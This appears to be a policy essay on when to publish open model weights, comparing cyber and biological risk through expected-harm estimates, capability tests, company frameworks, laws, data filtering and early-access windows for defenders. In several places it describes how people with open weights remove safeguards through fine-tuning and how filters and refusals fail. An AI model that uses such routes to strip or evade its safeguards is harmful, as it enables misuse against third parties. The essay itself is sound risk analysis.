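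A shared limit on harm can work for cyber and biological risk if each domain has its own tests. A shared score is a poor guide to danger in either domain. Developers usually have to make a single decision about whether to release a model's weights, and the hard question is whether gains in software can make up for losses in biology.

### One limit on harm

A shared limit could start from California's AI law, SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of a single incident: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a government instead used these amounts to limit the expected harm that publishing a model adds each year, with $1 billion for cyberattacks and 50 deaths for epidemics.

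In software, the limit would allow cybercrime, which costs roughly $500 billion a year, to rise by 0.2%. In biology, it would allow the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people to rise by 0.05 percentage points. If the epidemic would kill 1.4 million, the average that Righetti's calculation implies, the chance could rise by only 0.0036 points, or one extra epidemic every 28,000 years. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a rise of 1.2 points if AI matched a team of virologists. That is 24 times the 0.05-point limit, although their forecast covers all AI models, not a single release.

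The same limit on harm can correspond to very different levels of capability. Suppose models are scored from 0 to 100 on general capability, and the limit is $1 billion of harm a year. Cyber harm rises by $0.1 billion with each point, so it reaches the limit at a score of 10. Biological harm stays near zero up to 70, because novices still fail in the laboratory, and then jumps to $20 billion. Cyber harm would therefore prevent a developer from releasing any model that scores above 10. But if defenders use the model to prevent as much cyber harm as attackers add, cyber harm would no longer restrict release, and the developer could release models scoring up to 70.

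Whoever sets a shared limit therefore has to decide whether it applies to the harm attackers add or to the net harm after counting defenders' use of the model. That choice can change which risk, cyber or biological, determines whether the model is released.

### A calculation for cyber risk

Anterola and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to derive common thresholds in a July 2026 paper that uses expected harm as its measure. For cyber risk, they divide the $500 billion that cybercrime costs each year among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. For each kind, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success.

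For example, they assume 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large companies, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview leads to 10% more attempts, 60% of which succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten kinds, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service.

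Anterola and colleagues multiply the total by a factor that depends on how a company releases the model. The factor is 2 for open weights because users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools.

| Who can use the model | Added cyber harm per year | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
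| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with a reference of $1 billion a year, taken from SB 53. With public access, the totals exceed it across the whole range. With vetted access, they stay below it, but only because of the assumption that vetting excludes almost all attackers. By their calculation, controls would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them, and nobody has shown that an existing vetting program does this.

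The researchers guessed both the multipliers and how the $500 billion divides among the ten kinds of attack. They also point out that SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while most of their total comes from many small crimes. Exceeding the reference therefore doesn't mean that a model would cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

Anterola and colleagues' largest simplification is that they count no benefit from defenders' use of AI. About $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume crime such as phishing, common malware and ransomware against small firms. They believe defenders' AI is most mature against these attacks, though they have no measurement to support this. If defenders stopped all of these added attacks, $18.25 billion a year would remain, still far above the reference.

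This check shows that the added harm is hard to eliminate, but not whether the model does more harm than good. Even complete success in the check would remove only the attacks that AI adds, leaving the existing $500 billion in losses unchanged. Defenders could also use the model to prevent some of those existing losses. Preventing about 14% of them would offset the whole $67.9 billion in added harm, and preventing about 27% would offset the $135.8 billion for open weights. The evidence on patching and installation doesn't settle whether defenders could achieve that.

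Two other assumptions could skew the estimate in opposite directions. The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from tests on a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues also multiply estimates for each stage of such an attack, which gives 8.4%, and they leave the sevenfold difference unresolved. The lower rate would reduce the remaining $18.25 billion to about $2.8 billion. However, the calculation counts only new attempts. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, attacks on large companies alone would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

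### A test in place of a dollar limit

Given these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues propose triggering safeguards with a test instead of a dollar figure. The test would run on the 32-step company network that AISI used to compare open and closed models. A company would have to add safeguards if its model could complete the whole attack within 100 million tokens at a rate distinguishable from zero. With the statistical interval they chose, a single success is enough.

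No model had completed the attack before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview eventually in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels for models that find and exploit unknown flaws on their own, and for models that break into well-defended targets.

The test and the dollar estimate can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Under the dollar estimate, a model that never completes the attack adds about $49.9 billion in harm a year through a public service, because it helps with phishing and other common crime. Doubling this for open weights gives nearly $100 billion. The open model GLM-5.2 got about as far into the network as Opus 4.5, which failed in all 15 attempts, so GLM-5.2 would probably pass the test. A $1 billion limit on added harm would have ruled it out. The results differ because the test checks for a new and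 dangerous ability, while the dollar estimate also includes ordinary crime that many weaker models can assist.

A test with ten attempts will also miss some dangerous models. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. Attackers may spend more than 100 million tokens, and performance on the network was still improving at that budget. If a test misses a danger, the developer can add safeguards later to a hosted model but not to an open one, which is a good reason to require more attempts and a larger token budget before publishing the weights.

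### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues found the evidence in biology too limited to support either a dollar figure or a working test, partly because there is no record of attacks to check estimates against.

A good test must be hard enough that leading models don't already do well on it, open to independent checking, and relevant to a complete attack. No biology test meets all three conditions. Anthropic's trials with people come closest, but outsiders can't repeat them.

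Anterola and colleagues do describe what a threshold could look like once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage. A computer would then combine the ranges in many simulated scenarios. Companies would have to add safeguards if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset limit, such as a doubling of the overall chance. This rule is cautious because it could require safeguards even when the typical scenario is well below a doubling. Only gains in getting materials, preparing an agent and releasing it would count, because models already do well at the planning stage.

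Until someone does this work, the effect of a missing number depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers may publish unless evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, every model passes in biology, but if they must first show that the risk is low, a sufficiently capable model may never pass. Released weights can't be recalled, which favors the second approach, but it could also block models that would add almost nothing to what an attacker can already do. Comparing a model with existing open ones, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, gives developers a practical way to meet this burden.

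### One score for both domains

A threshold based on general ability would be much simpler than separate tests, but dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity haven't arrived together. OpenAI's o3 had matched a team of virologists on a written test by April 2025, while a model first completed the 32-step network attack a year later. A general threshold low enough to cover o3 would also have covered many models that couldn't carry out a full cyberattack, while one set at the level of GPT-5.5 would have missed o3.

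Even within software, abilities improve at different speeds. Anterola and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, while its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. An average can hide such differences. A model that scores 90 in biology and 10 in cybersecurity has the same average as one that scores 50 in both, but publishing them would pose different dangers.

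General measures are more useful for deciding which models to examine. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, but regulators can apply the threshold before anyone has tested the model.

Anterola and colleagues use a general index for only one domain, automated AI research, where the worry is how fast AI improves overall. Their threshold there is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for three months or more. Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

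### One file, one decision

The developer of a general-purpose model has to turn separate results for software and biology into one decision. One option is to require the model to pass in every domain. If H is the harm that publishing the model adds in a domain and L is the limit there, the developer publishes only if

H_cyber ≤ L_cyber and H_bio ≤ L_bio.

The other option is to add up the benefits and harms across all domains, as in the break-even calculation, and release the weights if the benefits are larger.

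Suppose publishing a model would prevent $20 billion a year in cyber losses, after subtracting the losses from new attacks, but would also raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points. If the average epidemic would kill 1.4 million people, the expected toll is 1,400 deaths a year, or $14 billion at $10 million per life. If the developer adds the two domains together, the net gain is $6 billion a year, so it publishes. If the model must instead pass a separate threshold in each domain, and the limit in biology is 50 expected deaths a year, it fails.

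The argument for adding up effects across domains is that a person harmed by a cyberattack matters as much as one harmed by an epidemic. Requiring a pass in every domain would allow $20 billion a year in losses that an open model could have prevented. Some of those losses would affect hospitals and other services that people's lives depend on.

One objection is that the sum depends on an epidemic's average death toll, the number people know least about. If the average epidemic killed 2.1 million people instead of 1.4 million, the biological cost would be $21 billion and the developer would withhold the model. Evidence from past outbreaks can't show which average is right. The developer also has an interest in the result and could choose the average that suits it.

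A second argument is that the sum should leave out gains that defenders could get through vetted access. If such access would prevent $15 billion of the $20 billion in cyber losses, publishing the weights prevents only $5 billion more, and the sum is negative.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is an example of defensive gains without open weights. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave the model to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. By then, OpenAI had used it to send Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Linux users can benefit from these patches without access to the model, though maintainers of less prominent software may not get the same attention.

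Adding up a model's estimated benefits and harms across both domains is reasonable when the estimates are reliable. Requiring a new and more capable model to pass in each domain seems safer in 2026, because the estimates are unreliable and the worst mistakes in biology would be much larger than those in software. Under this rule, a model that fails in biology stays private however much it would help software defenders, unless the developer can reduce its biological abilities without damaging its other abilities.

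### A release judged in both domains

OpenAI applied something close to this rule when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained versions of the model further to make them as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that these versions performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both domains. The model might slightly increase biological capabilities compared with other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish.

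The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to judge o3 below High. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, o3 had already met the condition under which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts raised their estimate of the risk. A later laboratory trial with novices supports OpenAI's judgment, but OpenAI could not have known the result at the time.

Comparing a model with other open models measures its marginal risk, but this can mislead if every developer does it in turn. If each new open model poses 5% more biological risk than the best one already available, each release looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. A developer can avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

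### What companies' thresholds cover

OpenAI's threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline of this kind. It depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, which include search engines but not a rival's 2026 model. Most companies use their thresholds, paraphrased in the table, to decide when a model needs more protection, not specifically whether to publish its weights.

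| Developer | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | **High:** removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | **High:** gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. **Critical:** enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work itself |
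| Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (2026 wording) | None in version 3.0 of its policy | **Lower:** significantly helps people with basic technical training. **Upper:** significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
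| Meta (2025 framework) | Gives significant help toward a listed catastrophic outcome | The same rule, with separate outcomes |
| Mistral (as of July 2025) | No published capability threshold | No published capability threshold |

OpenAI uses the same two labels for biology and cybersecurity, but "High" doesn't refer to the same expected harm in both. Its cyber levels depend on what the model can do, with no comparison to other tools. Google DeepMind's level uses a world without generative AI as its baseline and requires severe expected harm. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

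Companies are still changing these policies. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept separate levels for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and added a new type of level to some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but says the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited external accountability.

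OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at this level as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

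Anthropic is the clearest case of a leading developer without a cyber threshold. Its earlier policy listed cyberattacks as a possible threshold without setting a level, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category, according to Anterola and colleagues. A later revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July.

Two releases in April 2026 show the difference a formal threshold makes. When GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, the company introduced safeguards and a program for vetted access. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network, but Anthropic's policy had no formal cybersecurity threshold for it to reach. Anthropic still restricted the model to selected users. However, outsiders had no stated rule to check that decision against, and a less cautious company could have released the model more widely.

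Thresholds matter most for companies that publish weights, but information about these companies is weaker. Meta's 2025 framework is unusual in addressing release directly. It says the company will not release a model that gives significant help toward one of the listed outcomes. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Meta then published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against this framework. It also found that Mistral had a system for moderating users' inputs but no further tests for dangerous capabilities.

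Anterola and colleagues cite a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR of 12 published safety policies. Nine of the 12 had capability thresholds in December 2025. None of the 12 came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, the Chinese developers of many of the strongest open models. Özcan and colleagues conclude that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

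### Where the law treats the domains differently

The law could fill this gap, but neither American nor European law sets a capability level above which a company may not publish weights. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and European rules.

SB 53 uses the same harm thresholds for both domains but sets different conditions for the model's role. For biological and similar weapons, the model must give a person expert-level assistance, while for cyberattacks it must act without meaningful human oversight. If someone used an open model to help write an exploit and then carried out a $1 billion attack, the law's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover it, though it would cover similar assistance with a biological weapon.

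The law also excludes information that people could find in similar form in a source other than an AI model, such as a textbook. Information available only from a rival's open-weight model doesn't qualify.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but it does not require them to comply with a shared threshold. Anterola and colleagues therefore say their cyber threshold can be verified now but not yet enforced.

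The European Union asks companies to analyze the domains separately. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate set of risk levels for each. The code also applies to open models. Özcan and colleagues explain that it emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users because developers can't easily monitor an open model once it is public.

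American export controls have applied to a model as a whole. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a license to give foreigners access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for all customers, whatever they used them for. This kind of control works only while a company runs the model.

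China's rules are especially relevant because so many open models come from China. Özcan and colleagues write that its 2023 rules on generative AI focus mainly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

### Four positions on a common rule

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that countries should keep terrorists from getting AI capabilities they could turn into weapons, as with nuclear material, by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards against misuse. They think open weights increase the danger from both AI hackers and AI virologists.

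This strategy means restricting technology that favors attackers and spreading technology that favors defenders. It is fairly easy to apply to DNA screening software or a vaccine design tool. A model that finds software flaws is much harder to classify, because attackers and defenders can ask it for the same thing. Restricting it would be sensible if attackers can use its findings before owners install fixes, but harmful if owners usually install them in time.

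Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models in tiers, according to how much evidence there is that they can control the risks. They reject a general preference for open or closed models, partly because the ten most downloaded open text models differ in size by a factor of up to about 400, so one rule for all open models would treat very different risks alike. Their approach could use separate tests for cyber and biological risk. But they leave it to testing institutes and other experts to set the thresholds, which has proved difficult in biology.

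Supporters of open release put more weight on general benefits. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that in July 2026, companies including Microsoft, Mistral, Palantir and Replit signed a letter calling for a strong open ecosystem in the United States. They argued that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable, and that competition keeps AI's gains from concentrating "in a few hands". The financial company Revolut said its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models.

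Any release rule should weigh these benefits as well as the harms. But the benefits do not show that a particular model is safe to publish, and savings on coding are not evidence about the risk in biology. Commercial interests also affect both sides of this argument. Mistral publishes open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones, and its head of international business said that open models carry "more risk by definition".

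In the same article, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replies that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them. This is a good argument that an open model can be secure for the company using it, but it doesn't address the concern that someone will use the model to attack others.

The remaining position is that there should be a uniform rule that outsiders can check. Anterola and colleagues argue that when thresholds are vague and incomparable, a company with weak ones puts pressure on the rest to loosen theirs. A company's caution also achieves less if a competitor publishes a similar model. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards that share definitions of good evidence and cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

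A uniform rule could set a different capability level for each domain. Every developer would have to pass the same cyber test and, once one exists, the same biology test before publishing a model. But if the rule binds only American companies and a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, attackers still get the capability, and the companies that complied lose customers. The rule would accomplish most if it covered the few developers whose open models are well ahead of the rest.

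In one respect, open weights are easier to audit than a hosted model. For a hosted model, an auditor has to check how well the company verifies customers, monitors use, prevents jailbreaks and protects the weights from theft. None of these controls applies once the weights are public, so the auditor of an open-weight model only needs to measure, before release, what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss.

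## Can a release be split by domain or staged over time?

If a model must stay within separate limits for cyber and biological risk, it could help software defenders and still fail because of the knowledge it contains about pathogens. Its developer could remove the dangerous biological knowledge before publishing the weights, or give the model to chosen defenders first and publish the weights after they have had time to use it. Removing knowledge is more promising in biology, while early access for defenders is more useful in software.

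### Taking biology out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of text. A developer can remove documents about dangerous biology from that collection before training starts. Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests because the model still has the knowledge, but it can recover much less from a model that never trained on those documents.

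*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data gives open-weight models tamper-resistant safeguards, which hold up better against attempts to train them away. How far a developer can rely on this depends on the model's size, how much its biology scores fall, whether its other abilities suffer, and how much further training the safeguard withstands. Size matters because a larger model may work out more of the missing material from related facts that the filter left in. People who have the weights can partly restore the filtered knowledge, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

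Dangerous documents are rare, so a filter mostly deletes harmless ones. Suppose a collection has 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would delete 99,000 dangerous documents and about 50 million harmless ones. A second check could clear 90% of the flagged harmless documents, cutting the loss to about 5 million. If it also misses 1% of the dangerous documents it sees, about 2,000 dangerous documents remain in the collection.

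Five million documents is only 0.05% of the collection, so the model's coding would hardly change. But most of the lost documents would be about ordinary virology, immunology and public health, which share a vocabulary with the dangerous documents. Losing them would mainly hurt people who want to use the model for vaccines or disease surveillance.

Arc Institute, a nonprofit research group, accepted a loss of this kind with Evo 2, a DNA model it released with open weights in 2025. It left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, and the model did poorly on human viruses as a result. This makes Evo 2 less useful for both designing and studying such viruses.

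A practical drawback of filtering is that a developer has to choose it before training, when nobody knows how capable the model will be. If tests later show that an unfiltered model is too dangerous to publish, the developer has to pay for another pretraining run. A developer could also train both versions, publish the filtered one and offer the unfiltered one to vetted biologists through a hosted service. That would preserve most of the benefit to defenders, at roughly twice the cost.

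How good the filter has to be depends on the release rule. In the earlier example, publishing a model prevented $20 billion a year in cyber losses and added 1,400 expected deaths from epidemics, valued at $14 billion. A filter that removed 80% of the added biological risk would reduce the expected deaths to 280 and raise the net gain from $6 billion to $17.2 billion. The model would still exceed a limit of 50 expected deaths a year. To meet that limit, the filter would have to remove more than 96% of the added risk, and nobody can yet measure biological risk precisely enough to show that a filter had done so.

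### Why hacking is harder to remove

A programming assistant doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen, but it does need to understand how programs go wrong. Suppose a shop's website shows customers their invoices at addresses ending in a number, and changing the number brings up someone else's invoice. A programmer who notices this can add a check that the invoice belongs to the customer, but a thief can use the same insight to start downloading invoices with almost no further work.

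Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* similarly argues, in discussing Claude Mythos Preview, that a combination of computing power, training on software, tools for probing programs and some autonomy can find flaws, build exploits and write patches. On this view, both the benefits and the risks come from the combination, which other groups can assemble with other models. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its argument also explains why deleting one kind of document from the training data is unlikely to make a strong programming model safe.

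*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and argues that defenders need offensive skill to predict how attacks will happen at scale. It says that data filtering, refusals and output filters fail against adversaries who control an open-weight model or develop offensive abilities on their own. It proposes confining AI agents trained for offense to audited test networks, which a laboratory can do only if it hasn't released the weights.

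The later steps of an attack may be easier to separate. Getting past the protections of a modern browser or operating system takes specialized techniques, which a developer might leave out of the training data. The Chinese technology company Tencent says it has tried something similar.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent (2026) announced its language model Hy4 on November 4, 2026 and promised to publish the weights with a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. Both came out on November 20. The model has 770 billion parameters, and its license lets anyone modify it and use it commercially.

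Tencent says it trained Hy4 only on defensive security material. According to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, the company kept data on fixing flaws and writing proofs of concept (small programs that demonstrate a flaw). It removed data on exploiting flaws, reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and breaking into systems.

Proofs of concept are the disputed part of this division, because an attacker can use one as the start of an exploit. OpenAI treated them as offense. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited Astra to code review and patching after tests showed that it could develop exploits. The two companies disagree about whether writing a proof of concept is defense or offense, which suggests that the split is hard to define.

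The excluded material is also useful to defenders. Companies hire specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and analysts use reverse engineering to find out what malware does. Defenders also need to know which flaws attackers could exploit, since attackers use only a small share of public flaws. If Tencent's filter worked well, Hy4 would be worse at these jobs too.

Two of Tencent's own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, audited Hy4 and found no obvious risk from its offensive abilities. Sunil and Baptista report in Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent found the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier to carry out. Tencent also said that Hy4 has a lot of biology knowledge but is weaker than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News'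 *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*.

The biological claim is plausible given the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, but it depends on Tencent's own judgment of what counts as meaningful help. Tencent describes removing only cybersecurity data, and cybersecurity is the domain where filtering is least likely to work. In biology, it relied on tests of the finished model.

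The cyber claim is harder to accept without outside evidence. According to Tencent's announcement, Hy4 can operate a computer through its command line, carry out long tasks and build complex software. Those general skills are a large part of what hacking takes, and a model could combine them with what it knows about security flaws. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reports that Tencent also published the base model, which has been pretrained but hasn't gone through the later stages in which developers usually train refusals. The filtered data is probably the main safeguard in that version.

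No outside group appears to have published a test of Hy4's dangerous abilities. AISI's simulated company network would be a good test, particularly if testers ran it on both Hy4 and an open model of similar general ability without such a filter, like GLM-5.3. They should then train both models further on hacking and compare them again. If Hy4 trailed clearly at first but caught up after a little training, the filter would deter casual attackers but not skilled ones.

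Tencent and Moonshot AI, both Chinese developers, are trying to limit hacking ability. Sunil and Baptista report that Moonshot restricted the offensive cyber abilities of its newest model in October. Even partial limits could slow opportunistic attackers, who account for much of the added harm in Commey's model.

### How much a head start is worth

Giving chosen defenders access to a model before its open release resembles reporting a software flaw privately and waiting for a fix before publishing it. The head start helps only if those defenders get protection into place before it ends and before attackers find a substitute.

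Commey gives the chance of this as

P = μ/(μ+λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ_S is again the attackers' substitution rate, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first factor is the probability that defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute. If μ is 3 a year and λ_S is 1 a year, defenders are first three times out of four. The second factor is the probability that at least one side succeeds before the window closes.

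In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ_S = 4). With a one-year window, the first factor is 0.5/4.5 = 0.111 and the second is 0.989, so P is about 0.11. A longer window would hardly help, since the chance of success would be only one in nine even if the window never ended.

If defenders instead need one month on average (μ = 12) and attackers are as fast as before, the first factor rises to 12/16, and a one-year window succeeds 75% of the time. A one-month window would succeed 55% of the time. A short window with fast defenders is therefore much more likely to succeed than a long one with slow defenders, and it delays the model's general benefits for less time.

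The formula describes one typical deployment. It leaves out differences in how quickly organizations install patches, patches that don't work, the chance that a chosen defender leaks the model, and how many people the chosen defenders protect. If a window succeeds for every participant but they run only a third of the vulnerable systems, the other two thirds are exposed when the window closes.

### How fast could biological defenders be?

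The table applies the formula to four kinds of protection, assuming a one-year window and attackers who take six months on average to find a substitute (λ_S = 2). The vaccine time is the 342 days between the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome and the US authorization of Moderna's vaccine. The other three times are assumptions.

| Protection | Average time | μ per year | Chance of success |
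|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a software fix | 2 months | 6 | 75% |
| Updating the software that screens DNA orders | 3 months | 4 | 67% |
| Authorizing a vaccine against a known virus | 342 days | 1.07 | 33% |
| Cleaning the air in most public buildings | 10 years | 0.1 | 4% |

In biology, μ varies by defense. Suppliers can update screening software almost as fast as companies can patch their systems, while better ventilation takes years of construction. Commey's scan of possible conditions used values of μ between 1 and 4. That range includes the screening update and barely includes the vaccine, but the slowest defenses are far outside it.

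The formula overstates a vaccine's chance of success because it assumes that defenders are equally likely to finish on any day of the window. That is reasonable for a quick patch, but a vaccine trial can't finish in its first week. For a six-month window, the formula puts the vaccine's chance of success at 27%, when the real chance at COVID-19 speed would be close to zero. If defenders need exactly 342 days and attackers find a substitute at a rate of 2 a year, a one-year window succeeds about 15% of the time.

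Nobody can finish a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker has yet to choose, whereas software defenders can also search their own code for flaws before anyone attacks. Most other preparation for a biological attack depends more on money and factories than on early access to a language model, so keeping the model private for another year would not speed it up much.

Substitutes for biological tools can also appear quickly. In May 2024, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but at first offered it only through a website that limited what users could do. In November it published the code for noncommercial use and began giving the weights to academic researchers who applied for them. That same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model with similar accuracy.

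Commercial interests probably explain much of the restriction on AlphaFold 3, because a sister company of Google DeepMind uses the technology to develop drugs. The case is still an informative test of managed access. A comparable open model appeared after six months, the average wait assumed in the table. But one case can't establish a rate, and a substitute for AlphaFold 3 is much less dangerous than one for a model that could guide someone through making a virus.

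Managed access may last longer for information than for models. Anyone who wanted a substitute for the screening data that Wittmann and colleagues withheld would have to repeat much of their work, and would gain little because the screening companies have already updated their tools. Defenders deployed most of their protection before the general announcement, which is the purpose of an early-access window.

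### Restricted models in 2026

The largest head starts of 2026 have been in cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to a few dozen major organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI began restricting its specialized cyber models to vetted users the same month. In October, Google gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

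These companies have not promised to publish the weights later, so the length of each window depends on when a rival's open model catches up. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the same capability threshold as Mythos Preview, which would mean the window closed after less than five months, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. At that lag, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November. In either case, an organization that takes two months to install a fix has time for two or three rounds of repairs.

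OpenAI divides access to Astra by person as well as by time. Ordinary users get help reviewing and patching code, while approved defenders can get fewer restrictions through Daybreak. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports some security researchers' complaint that limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders leave them worse off than attackers who use open models without safeguards. The complaint is reasonable, but it supports loosening the tier's limits at least as much as it supports publishing Astra's weights, which would free attackers from the same limits.

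Developers of open models have used much shorter delays. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening the hosted version to everyone, so attackers and defenders got access at the same time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while the company tested and strengthened its controls. If Z.ai had given chosen defenders the model during those two weeks, and they had needed two months on average to deploy protection, they would have had a 20% chance of finishing before the release, according to the formula.

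### How many flaws did defenders fix first?

OpenAI has published the clearest counts. By April 2026, its security tool Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws, according to Expert Insights' *OpenAI Fires Back at Anthropic With A New Agent*. For comparison, organizations disclosed 10,740 flaws of all severities in August.

OpenAI released further results with GPT-6 Cyber in November. Besides the flaws in Firefox, the model found a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 for each of the 948 potential issues. OpenAI, which says it does this work for free, can afford that, but most volunteer projects can't.

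News accounts of the Linux results differ. The Vanguard USA cites a CyberScoop report that the model developed exploits for 948 flaws and that the owners had patched everything it found. It also cites TechCrunch, which describes patches prepared for 948 potential issues. A potential issue may turn out to be harmless, and a patch protects users only after maintainers accept it and users install it. All the counts come from OpenAI, which sells the tools.

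Even an accurate count of fixes doesn't show how much harm a window prevented, because attackers might never have found most of the flaws. Once an open model matches the restricted one, researchers could run a better test. They could use the open model to search the same software as it was before the window began, then count how many of the flaws it finds had been fixed by the time its weights came out. If 80% had been fixed, the window would have removed most of the flaws that attackers could find in that software with the open model. Researchers should count installed fixes separately, since the organizations that patch last would still be exposed.

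### Combining the two

A developer could filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data, give software defenders access to the model for several months, and then publish the weights. The filtering would have to make the biology risk acceptable on its own, because a delay adds little protection in biology. The delay would then need to address only software risks, which defenders could use the time to reduce.

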